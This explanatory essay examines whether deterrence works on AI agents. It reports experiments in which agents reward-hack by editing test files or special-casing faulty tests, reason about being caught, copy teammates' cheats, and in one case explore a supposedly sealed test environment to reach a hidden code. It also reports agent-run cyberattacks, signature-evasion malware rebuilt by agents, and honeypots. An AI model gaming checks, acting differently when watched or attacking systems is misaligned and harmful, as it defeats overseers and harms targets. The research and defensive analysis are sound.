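Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether agents behave better when told that someone will check their work. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For instance, a temperature converter should turn 100°C into 212°F, but the faulty test expected 210. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and not to edit the test file, and said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

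An honest agent could write a correct program, let the faulty test fail and report the problem. Ozer and Nti counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the faulty test. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means reaching a measured goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The agent clearly breaks a rule to get a result, though this isn't a crime.

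In half of the runs, the instructions also said that a human auditor would review every file change after the task, but they mentioned no penalty. The experiment therefore tested the effect of expecting to be checked, which is closer to *p*, the chance of capture, than to *S*, the punishment. Five models completed 600 runs, and Ozer and Nti later added two more models and 240 runs.

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice | Cheating runs in which the agent clearly explained the conflict |
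|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | None cheated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 19 of 103 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% | 70 of 83 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% | 0 of 120 |

Ozer and Nti registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. Across the five original models, the notice reduced the odds of cheating by an estimated 40 per cent, but the margin of error ran from a 65 per cent reduction to a 2 per cent increase. After correction for testing several hypotheses at once, the p-value was 0.093, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The planned test therefore did not establish that the notice works.

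The comparisons for individual models were not planned, so they are weaker evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain why Kimi cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the notice and 26 with it. Averaging across models, as across people, can also hide a real effect on some of them. In this experiment, the effect of surveillance depended on the model, and the models fell into groups much like Pogarsky's. The Claude models followed the rule with or without the notice, GPT-5.6 and Kimi cheated less with it, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini hardly changed.

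The notice may also have worked without deterring the agents, because an agent might treat the mention of an auditor as a sign that the rules matter more than the test results. The notice specifically mentioned edits to the test file, but GPT-5.6 and Kimi never edited that file. When they cheated, they rewrote their own programs to fit the faulty test. The experiment can't show whether they cheated less because they expected to be checked or because they interpreted the task differently.

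The notice changed what even the agents that did not cheat less wrote. The share of cheating runs that included reasoning about possible detection rose from 18 to 53 per cent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 per cent for Qwen. The prospect of review led one Qwen agent to prepare a justification, but it still broke the rule by editing the test file. It reasoned that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary".

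The models' answers to hypothetical questions were also a poor guide to whether they would cheat. Ozer and Nti had first asked them about dilemmas at work, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped. When the models imagined having human impulses, DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes refused because they might be caught or damage their reputation. GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons in 88 of its 100 refusals and never mentioned being caught. It then cheated in 86 per cent of the coding runs, and it was the only one of the three to cheat less when it saw the notice.

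Claude, one of the models under test, helped Ozer and Nti write the data-collection code. However, they measured cheating from the agents' finished programs and released the transcripts so others could check the results. A bigger limitation is that each task was small and nobody was harmed. An agent that cheats when writing a temperature converter may behave differently when it could break into a company.

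### Threats, criticism and tips

Ozer and Nti also put the agents under pressure, telling them in some runs that they had failed repeatedly and in others that they faced shutdown. Among the three original models that cheated, the cheating rate was 68 per cent without pressure, 86 per cent after repeated failure and 67 per cent under the shutdown threat. The planned test, which combined both kinds of pressure, was again not statistically significant after correction.

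The shutdown threat put pressure on the agents but did not penalise cheating, so it could not have shown whether punishment deters. But it made no difference, which suggests that these agents were not simply trying to avoid being switched off. Ozer and Nti suggest that a model may recognise a dramatic threat as a sign of a test, whereas repeated criticism looks like ordinary work.

Their study also examined patience, which matters because a swift penalty should deter people who give little weight to the future. They gave seven models a questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, such as $11 today or $30 in a week. They used the answers to estimate a discount rate, *k*. In the usual formula, a delayed reward keeps 1 / (1 + *k* × days) of its value, so a higher *k* means less patience. All the models were patient at the start, with typical rates between 0.0003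 and 0.006. Even at 0.006, a reward a month away keeps about 85 per cent of its value.

A sentence about being under pressure raised the rate by a factor of 2.8 when it appeared at the start of a conversation, and by a factor of 12.6 when it came after the model had already answered the questionnaire once. Ozer and Nti think the models treated the repeated question as a request for a different answer. If so, the models have no stable level of impatience that a swift penalty could work on.

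Other experiments on threats mostly measure the quality of answers. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, threatened models or offered them tips before asking difficult academic questions. Performance changed sharply on some questions, but there was no meaningful overall effect and no reliable way to predict which questions would change. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini gave better responses when threatened, although its design can't establish that the threats caused the improvement. Neither study measured rule-breaking, which threats might reduce or increase even if they don't improve answers.

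*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) comes closer to deterrence because its models had to decide whether to give in to a threat. In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, and the researchers had to add instructions telling them not to. Becker's kind of deterrence requires a serious threat to have more effect than an empty one, so it can't work on a model that resists every threat or gives in to every threat.

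### Seeing another agent punished

Punishment can also deter people who only hear about it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that allow a rough test of whether the same is true of agents. The agents again worked on programming problems with a faulty test. Their instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the tests, but allowed them to write "ABORT" and explain the problem instead. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in only 7 per cent of cases when it worked alone.

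Vaid then gave agents a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. In teams whose members submitted their own work, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated, although it was almost always labelled as rejected.

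The closest thing to a public punishment was a line added below an accepted cheat, stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the agent responsible had been penalised. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so most agents still cheated after reading about the penalty. The penalty may also have had less influence than the news that the cheat no longer counted as a success, since the line reported both.

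The punishment may have had limited effect partly because the file also showed how to cheat. Every correct program failed the faulty test, and the teammate's code was a working example of how to pass it. Vaid thinks agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance looks like permission and because the record shows them how. News of a burglar's arrest can frighten other burglars without teaching them to open a lock, but a shared record of punished code also teaches the method. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them spreading.

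Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. This agrees with Ozer and Nti's result but doesn't show that Claude models are always resistant. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. The ranking of models can change with version and setting, so an operator can't assume that a model that behaved well in one test will behave well in another.

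### Training as the nearest thing to punishment

Specific deterrence, which punishes offenders to discourage them from reoffending, relies on their remembering the punishment. It has little effect on an AI agent because a released model normally keeps the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, however its individual runs turn out. If an operator catches an agent cheating and ends the run, the next run of the same model starts with no memory of it unless somebody passes on a record.

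In two of Vaid's experiments, seeing a cheat accepted affected agents' later behaviour much more when the conversation continued than when only notes were passed on. In the first, agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work in view. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none. In the second, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the gap narrowed to 39 against 32 per cent. Both experiments studied the spread of a bad habit, but a lesson learned from a penalty might fade in the same way.

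A developer can change a model's behaviour more lastingly through training, by scoring the behaviour and adjusting the model's weights to make low-scoring behaviour less likely. Like punishment, the adjustment follows misconduct and makes it rarer, and it affects every later copy of the model. But the model doesn't have to expect a penalty or understand why its behaviour scored badly for this to work. In the inequality, deterrence raises the probability of punishment (*p*) or its severity (*S*) and leaves the offender's preferences alone, whereas training changes something closer to the preferences.

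Training also works only on what the developer can detect. Lemieux and Abouzeid consider which forms of deterrence carry over to agents, and the form that depends on perceived risk does so only in part. Some models behave differently when their text suggests that someone is watching, but not always for the better. In one follow-up test, Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

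Lemieux and Abouzeid see a closer parallel with restrictive deterrence. Penalising the visible signs of misconduct can hide it without ending it. They stress that this is an analogy, because nobody has shown that a model under training and a drug dealer avoiding the police change their behaviour through the same process.

### Does anything in a model work like fear?

Fear is a feeling, but it also makes people hold back or run away. A model could have an internal state that made it hold back at signs of danger without feeling anything. That would be enough for deterrence, so whether a model holds back is best treated separately from whether it feels fear. Ozer and Nti similarly use the term "functional self-control" for behaviour that resembles human self-control, without making any claim about inner experience.

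Ozer and Nti found that agents wrote about being caught in 163 of the 467 runs in which they cheated. One GPT-5.6 agent, under threat of shutdown, wondered "if the grader would catch it" and then added a special case anyway. A nervous person might write the same words, but a model trained on human writing can produce them without any such feeling. The figure also leaves out agents that thought about detection and then decided not to cheat, so it can't show whether such thoughts restrain them.

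Fear-like language can also go with more rule-breaking. When Ozer and Nti had the models answer hypothetical dilemmas as themselves, the models chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. When told to assume human stress, frustration and a drive for self-preservation, they did so in 64 of 700. In the human role, DeepSeek chose the shortcut in 25 per cent of the dilemmas without pressure and in 65 per cent under a threat of shutdown. The models were playing a part, but an agent with something like human fear would not necessarily be safer, because fear of failure pushes towards cheating even though fear of capture pushes away from it.

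Written reasoning can also leave out what caused a model's behaviour, so interpretability researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Vaid studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. He trained a probe, a simple detector, to recognise the pattern that appears in its activations when it has been told that cheating is permitted. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, the model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label.

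This suggests that the model internally represents an accepted cheat partly as permission, though the margins of error for the two scores overlap. The model is also much smaller than the ones in most of Vaid's experiments. Because he measured the pattern without changing it, the result doesn't prove that the pattern causes cheating.

Permission is also different from fear. To look for a working equivalent of fear, researchers could train a probe to detect when a model expects to be caught, check that the probe's reading rises with the real risk, and then strengthen the internal pattern it detects to see whether the model cheats less. If it did, that would show the model has a state that restrains it as fear restrains people, but not that it feels afraid.

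### Clear rules and fewer excuses

The provocation and excuse levers were designed for human feelings, but versions of both affect agents. Repeated criticism, for example, made Ozer and Nti's agents cheat more. Lemieux and Abouzeid also count a task with no permitted solution as a provocation. They propose setting feasible tasks or giving agents an approved way to stop and report that a task can't be done.

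When models chose a shortcut in the hypothetical dilemmas, their answers contained an average of 3.23 neutralisations, the excuses that criminologists have identified in human offenders, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. The most common were that the model wasn't responsible and that it had no choice. In the coding tasks, agents recognised the conflict in 97 per cent of the cheating runs, so few of them cheated by mistake. They usually argued that another instruction mattered more. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them."

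Ozer and Nti then tried removing that excuse by adding text stating that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it. The agent was to leave such a test failing and explain the conflict, and reporting it was an acceptable outcome. All seven models repeated the tasks with this text and no auditor notice, both with and without the pressure of repeated failure. None cheated in any of the 280 runs, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. In the matching earlier runs, the five models that cheated did so 88 per cent of the time.

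This is the only direct comparison here between a clear rule and a warning about surveillance, and the rule was far more effective. It worked on Gemini, which had cheated in every run, and on DeepSeek and Qwen, which had ignored the auditor. But Ozer and Nti added the rule condition after the main experiment and compared it with runs they had already completed. The rule also settled which instruction took priority, specified exactly what the agent should do and made an honest failure acceptable, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

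A result of zero also doesn't rule out cheating. If the 200 runs by the five models that had previously cheated were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, an agent that faced such a choice 10,000 times would cheat about 150 times.

Vaid's results show that a clear rule can also lose its effect. His agents had an explicit rule and an approved way out from the start, and most followed the rule when they worked alone. Adding a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised cheating among single agents to 30 of 68, compared with 4 of 68 among team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Ozer and Nti's instructions contained a similar sentence, but the text they added still prevented all cheating, perhaps because it addressed the exact conflict, while Vaid's rule was more general. Ozer and Nti's agents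 also had no cheating teammates to copy.

Reminders from other agents helped in Vaid's experiments when they came early enough. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, such a warning was much less effective if the system had already accepted a teammate's cheat. In that case 82 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the teammate's cheat had no label.

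All of these experiments assume that the operator wants the agent to behave. That is usually true in an undirected attack, where a clearer rule from the operator might have prevented the harm. In a directed attack, the operator tells the agent to commit the offence and often supplies an excuse, such as a claim that a client has authorised a security test. Removing excuses can then work only if the provider has trained the model to check such claims or to refuse despite them.

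## Which barriers still stop an agent that never tires?

An operator who wants a break-in won't give the agent a rule against it, so the target's owner has to make the attack fail or make it too expensive. In the inequality, that means lowering q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or raising a, the cost of an attempt. Without the punishment term, an attempt is worthwhile if q·v is greater than a.

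Suppose a target is worth $500 to an attacker and each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, so an attempt brings in $10 on average. If an attempt takes $100 of human labour, it isn't worth making, and the target is safe even if its defences are poor. If an agent can do the same work for $2 of computing, it makes an average profit of $8 per attempt, and the same target is no longer safe.

To protect it again, the owner has to raise the cost per attempt above $10 or cut the chance of success below 0.4 per cent, since 0.4 per cent of $500 is $2. Raising the cost to $4 and cutting the chance to 0.8 per cent would also remove the attacker's profit. As computing gets cheaper, the chance of success has to fall further, to below 0.04 per cent if an attempt costs $0.20.

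An agent can also try the same target repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, 35 attempts give about an even chance of getting in and cost only $70. Some barriers only make attempts slower, more expensive or more likely to fail, so an agent that keeps trying may still get in. Others close the route, so repetition doesn't help.

### What an attempt costs

Recent tests suggest that a few dollars is a realistic price for a successful attack. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten websites built for the test, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident, such as a database left open to the internet. Agents running on three leading models of 2025 had to exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden code. They solved nine of the ten. Counting failed runs, each success cost under $1 on six sites and between $1 and $10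 on the other three.

On those three sites the agents succeeded in only 30 to 60 per cent of runs, at about $2 a run. Even at 30 per cent, five runs give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success for about $10. Seven of the nine flaws carried bounties of between $2,000 and $27,500, which companies pay to people who report a weakness. A thief might earn far less than that from the same flaw and still make a profit.

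These costs exclude the work of building and supervising the agents, and they depend on somebody pointing the agents at the right site. Agents given only the domain that hosted all the sites found fewer flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and were less likely to follow up on promising signs.

Operators no longer need much skill either. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused hacking problems from an earlier study at RAND, an American research organisation. Even technically trained participants in that study almost never solved the harder problems, despite having eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. With models available in April 2026, Claude Code solved every problem in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking,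 and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The best-known cost figure for attacks on real targets is $50 per successful break-in, from the campaign of October 2026. It comes from Fagerland's own account, *Inside Cairn* (2026), which attributes 14 exposed control panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to the busiest attacker. He estimated that projects cost about $5 each, including those that failed, and that about 10 per cent succeeded, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026).

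The cost and success figures are both uncertain because Fagerland could not see how much computing the agents used, and different groups counted different things as success. But even at three times the estimate, a break-in would cost only $150, far less than the same hours of human work.

The attacker had also chosen the sites carefully. A typical task in *Inside Cairn* described the targets as real shops with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, and a program had already checked that each one accepted orders. Herley argued that attackers struggle to tell from visible signs which targets are valuable. A working checkout is such a sign, and software can test for it with almost no effort.

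### Puzzles, limits and delays

A CAPTCHA asks visitors to read distorted letters or pick out pictures, on the assumption that software can't. Image-recognition models can now solve many of these puzzles, and attackers could already pay people to solve them in bulk. Some sites instead check details of visitors' browsers and connections without asking them to do anything. Zakaria (2026), a programmer, had an AI model write a tool that imitates Chrome closely enough to get past the passive version of this check from Cloudflare, a large internet security company.

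Rate limits cap how many requests one visitor can make in a given time, but they work badly against an attacker who can appear to be many visitors. A website operator who posts as Symbiote reported more than a million requests from over 500,000 internet addresses, apparently hacked computers around the world. That is an average of about two requests per address, so even a limit of ten would probably have blocked few of them. This is one anonymous report, but any attacker with enough addresses can stay under a per-address limit in the same way.

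A limit on password guesses holds better if it counts them against each account. If a login page allows ten wrong passwords a day per account, an attacker gets 3,650 guesses a year, no matter how many computers they use. But a stranger can lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose.

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a proof-of-work scheme against spam, in which an email sender's computer would perform a calculation for every message. Ordinary people would hardly notice the delay, but spammers would run out of computing time. Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how much work the scheme would need to require and concluded that it was not viable, in large part because spammers used hijacked computers to do the work.

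Suppose a computer must spend a minute solving a puzzle for each message it sends. A spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers could still send 14.4 million messages a day, while a charity with one computer and 50,000 subscribers would need about 35 days to send a newsletter. A harder puzzle would slow both by the same factor.

Laurie (2004), in the mailing-list post *Proof-of-work analysis*, stated the conclusion more narrowly, saying that proof-of-work can't be a complete solution in itself. Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 with *Proof of Work Can Work*, a paper that CircleID summarises. They proposed giving easy puzzles to senders with a good reputation and hard puzzles to suspicious ones. That could work, but the reputation system would then do most of the filtering.

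Website owners have since revived the idea against AI crawlers, programs that copy whole websites to collect data. A tool called Anubis makes each visitor's browser solve a puzzle before the page loads. Codeberg, which hosts open-source software, found that Anubis blocked most scraping for several months. According to Scrappey, a web-scraping company, Codeberg reported in August 2025 that many bots had learned to solve the puzzles. Scrappey also cites a finding by the security researcher Tavis Ormandy that a purpose-built program solves them much faster than an ordinary browser.

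Honest visitors therefore bear much of the burden. Zakaria points out that a bot can solve a puzzle once and reuse the pass, while people lose seconds waiting. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, complains that the tool blocked his usual way of reading the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive. A reply to Symbiote defended the method by noting that a crawler using 500,000 addresses would need a separate pass for each. But if a pass takes one second of computing and an hour of computing costs $0.05, all 500,000 would cost about $7.

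Proof-of-work is even weaker against agents that break in, because they already spend dollars on each target. In the worked example, the owner has to raise the cost of an attempt by more than $8. With computing at $0.05 an hour, the puzzle would have to run for more than 160 hours, about a week, and every honest visitor's computer would have to run it too. Simple delays add almost nothing to the attacker's costs, since an agent uses hardly any computing while it waits. They help mainly if somebody uses the extra time to notice the attack.

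Obscurity, which means hiding a weak point instead of fixing it, has a mixed record. Wiz Research and Irregular asked an agent to find out how an intruder had entered a real company's server. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, all within the few web directories its instructions listed, and found nothing. A human investigator tried a longer list of likely addresses and in about five minutes found what the intruder had found, a forgotten control page that still had its default password.

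Agents were more persistent by October 2026. In one break-in described by Claims Journal, they found no weakness in a large company's public application, so they searched digital records for related systems. They found a control panel on one and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on the server. Obscurity still slows agents down, but the extra hours now add little to the expense of an attack.

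### An agent that chose its own targets

Much simpler measures stopped another agent in May 2026. A hacker based in Zhuhai, China, had set it to work over the messaging app Telegram. The agent opened a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed its logs to the internet. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the record of one session, in which the operator gave the agent a single task and no further instructions.

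The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It picked a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, downloaded a public attack tool and listed 84 Langflow installations. The tool identified one target as vulnerable, but the attack worked only if the owner had switched on automatic login or shared a workflow publicly, and this owner had done neither. The agent wrote that the number of installations it could exploit was "probably 0" and that it should look for flaws in more widely used software.

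The agent then compared ten product families by number of installations and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for popular attack tools. It chose n8n, a program for automating routine computer tasks, with 647,017 installations worldwide and 25,209 in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations, contacted roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a web form that accepts files without a login, but the only forms the agent found on those three required a login. The record ends after the agent scanned more than 50 further installations and found no open form.

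The same hacker had more success by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the hacker stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment, and ran commands on 11 servers that hosted programming notebooks. These attacks used different flaws, so they don't allow a fair comparison of the hacker's skill with the agent's.

The owners of the three vulnerable n8n installations had not installed the available updates, but a login requirement protected them. Unit 42 calls the margin narrow because targets with weaker default settings would have been open to the attack. The agent sampled only about 0.4 per cent of the Chinese installations, so its failure is weak evidence that the rest were safe.

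### Measures that close a route

A login requirement is one of several measures that can close a route completely. Each of them also leaves something open.

| Measure | What it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Patching (installing updates that repair known flaws) | Any number of attacks on the repaired flaw | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Phishing-resistant login (a passkey or security key that works only on the genuine site) | Fake login pages and guessed passwords | Theft of the token that keeps a user logged in |
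| Limited permissions | Using one stolen account to reach everything | Whatever that account is allowed to do |
| Separated networks | Moving from the entry point to more valuable systems | Any connection that somebody overlooked |

An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 shows what happens without such measures. Tenable, which sells security software, reports in *The Agentic AI threat cluster* that agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Like the DeepSeek agent, they searched online for alternatives when a technique failed.

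The agents got in by familiar routes. A security specialist quoted by TechRadar lists exposed development systems, data services with no login, a service that accepted login tokens without checking that they were genuine, and passwords built from employees' ID numbers. Ordinary access controls would have closed all of these, so the agents' persistence mattered mainly because the routes were open.

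Separated networks help because the attacker has to succeed several times. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of entering a network and a 10 per cent chance of getting from there to the valuable data, the whole attack has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, which is below the 0.4 per cent threshold in the worked example. This calculation assumes that the agent gets one try at each boundary, but an agent that can stay inside and keep trying may eventually cross the second one.

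Two cases support that caution. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which agents got through a company's defences by each working on a different layer. This would normally take human teams about two weeks. In the Wiz and Irregular tests, one agent failed to break into its target website and began to explore its own test environment, which the testers had believed was sealed. It found an open connection to a database that contained the hidden code.

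The case for phishing-resistant login and limited permissions rests more on how they work than on reported attacks. A passkey gives a fake login page nothing the attacker can use, however convincing the agent's email was. Passkeys don't help once a thief has a valid login token, like those a ShinyHunters affiliate copied, but limited permissions restrict what the thief can do with each token.

### Where a blocked agent goes next

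The DeepSeek agent changed both its target and its method in a single session. Human offenders do this more slowly, if they do it at all, because they have to learn new places and methods. The agent knew no neighbourhood better than others, and it could learn a new method by downloading somebody else's code.

Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target research in minutes. This estimate may be too high, since the agent contacted only about 40 machines in the sample, and Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. Even so, the agent found a new method and a far larger group of targets without help from its operator.

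Small organisations lose the protection of not being worth an attacker's time. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from a University of Texas centre that helps colleges with security, observes that attackers no longer have to ask whether a community college is worth an afternoon. An attacker who has to spend hours on each target would skip most small organisations, but an agent that searches by software version finds them along with everyone else.

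Prevention still helps when attackers can easily move to another target, because every closed target makes their search longer. The average cost of a break-in is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. At $5 an attempt and 10 per cent success, that is $50. If owners closed nine in ten of the open targets, success would fall to 1 per cent and each break-in would cost $500. An attacker who earns less than that per break-in would lose money and might stop, which would also protect owners who had done nothing, an effect known as diffusion of benefits.

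This protection is weaker if the agent can recognise open targets before spending much on them. The DeepSeek agent checked version numbers first, which costs far less than a full attack. The protection also depends on many owners closing their routes. If only a few do, the agent moves on to the others for a few dollars more.

### How long a closed route holds

The Wiz and Irregular sites and the RAND problems contained deliberate flaws and had no active defenders. They show how quickly agents find a planted flaw, but not how long a barrier without one would hold. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests are more complex and expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

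The October 2026 campaign is a rough substitute, but its success rate of about 10 per cent fits two very different explanations. If every site was equally vulnerable and chance decided the outcome, a site would have about a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven attempts, so at roughly a day per attempt, about half the sites would fall within a week. If one site in ten had an open route and the others had none, those others could survive any number of attempts by the same agents. A researcher could test which explanation is right by running the agents again, with the owners' permission, on sites that had withstood them.

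UT Austin RSOC advises institutions to assume that attackers will, within days, try to exploit any serious flaw that has public attack code. An owner who installs updates once a month leaves a new flaw open for about two weeks on average. That risk was tolerable when attackers had to choose each target by hand.

Better models also shorten the time. Almost everyone who had a chatbot from August 2025 failed to solve the harder RAND problems, but agents using models from the following April solved them within an hour. Part of that improvement came from replacing chatbots with agents rather than from better models. Still, the fact that no agent passes a test today is weak evidence that none will pass it next year.

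Earlier intrusions can also give later attackers a way in. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use the progress another model had already made on a system, which saved it time and money. Repairing the original flaw is therefore not enough if the owner leaves the intruder's changes in place. Login requirements and separated networks tend to last longer than patches, because they can keep strangers away from flaws that nobody has found yet.

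## Do detection and loss of reward still work?

An owner who can't keep an intruder out can still raise the risk by detecting and interrupting the break-in, or reduce the reward by making sure it earns the intruder little. Detection can both frighten and interrupt a human thief, as police patrols do. If the offender is an agent that gives no thought to being caught, detection can still interrupt it and may produce evidence that leads to the operator. The effect of reducing the reward changes less, because the operator receives the gain whether a person or an agent carries out the break-in.

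### Speed, authority and someone to act

Defenders have to interrupt an attack before the attacker has taken what they want, which may leave only a few hours. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk data theft at one software company within hours. In another break-in, they used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

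Suppose a theft takes three hours and sets off an alert at once. If the victim's staff check alerts once a day and the theft starts at a random time, they have a 12.5 per cent chance of looking while it is going on. If they check every hour, they see the alert after half an hour on average and have two and a half hours left to act. The detection software is the same in both cases. At Hugging Face, too, the security system picked up the signals, but the on-call staff never received an alert.

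Whoever reads the alert also needs the authority to disable an account or disconnect a server without waiting for a manager. Companies hesitate to give that authority because a false alarm could take a working shop offline.

Cutting off only part of an attacker's access may achieve little. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new keys and logins inside their victims' systems, so they kept their access when the victims replaced the stolen ones. The activist who attacked European political parties tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring them would have brought the infection back.

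There is some evidence that active defence holds up against capable models. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and kept from general release. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. But it struggled to get into a hardened network with active defenders. The result doesn't separate the effect of the defenders from that of the hardening, and newer models may do better.

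### Malware that rebuilds itself

Security products often recognise malware by its signature, a pattern in the code that analysts have seen before. When a vendor adds a signature, every customer's computer can block that version. Attackers then have to write a new version, which has been one of the main burdens defenders could impose on them.

The Russian-linked espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report used agents to monitor whether any security product had flagged its malware. If one had, agents found the part that was detected, changed it and rebuilt the program, repeating this until no product flagged it. They then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

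Anthropic considers its findings consistent with earlier reports on Midnight Blizzard. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the US government has linked that group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Attackers who rebuild faster have working malware for more of the time. If a new version works for d days before a signature catches it, and the attacker needs r days to replace it, the attacker has working malware for d / (d + r) of the time. If d is seven days, an attacker who needs a week to rebuild has working malware half the time, while one whose agents need an hour has it more than 99 per cent of the time. Vendors could respond by finding each version sooner, but they would have to catch it within an hour to bring the faster attacker down to half.

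Some of the group's programs also froze security updates on the victim's computer so that new signatures would never arrive. A separate Chinese-speaking group used agents to search for flaws in a major intrusion detection product, and found several that nobody had known about.

Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detection faster than defenders can improve it. This applies best to detection by signature. Rebuilding a program changes its appearance, but the attacker still has to take certain actions to reach the goal. The Russian-linked group exported whole mailboxes, registered its own devices on victims' accounts and changed the records that direct hotel guests' internet traffic. An owner can set an alert for each of these actions without knowing about the malware.

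Detecting attackers by their behaviour is difficult because honest people do some of the same things. For example, an administrator may export a mailbox because an employee has left. The group also got into email accounts by abusing a genuine sign-in process, so its logins could look legitimate. A company that sets its alert threshold too low will flood its staff with false alarms, but raising it too far means missing the theft.

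### Decoys

A decoy avoids most of that problem because nobody has an honest reason to touch it. Security specialists call a fake server a honeypot, and a fake password or key a honeytoken. A company might leave a file named "passwords.txt" on a server and set an alert for anyone who tries the passwords in it.

Researchers first used decoys to find out how common AI attackers were. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet and hid instructions in them that an AI agent might obey but a person or an ordinary script would not. They also analysed the timing of the replies. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, about one per million attempts. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard showed 16.6 million interactions, 14 potential agents and three that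 had passed both tests.

These counts are probably too low, since an agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like any other attacker. They also predate most of the 2026 cases. They are mainly useful as a baseline from a time when agents were rare among attackers.

In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) later tested whether agents fall for traps. They gave 21 models 174 samples of the kind of material an attacker collects about a target, such as lists of files and web addresses. Some entries were real weaknesses and some were traps. The models chose what to attack, and the researchers compared their choices with those of 47 human security testers from an earlier study.

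| | Models | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Fell for a trap | 78.5% | 37% |
| Correctly identified a real weakness | 77.6% | 44% |
| Effect of traps on attacks against real weaknesses | No significant effect | 22% fewer |

When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73 per cent of the time. Models that noticed traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Perhaps recognising danger makes a person hold back, while nothing comparable restrains the model. The test is only weak evidence for this, because choosing an entry on a list carried no penalty and set off no alarm. A model told to stay hidden might have chosen differently.

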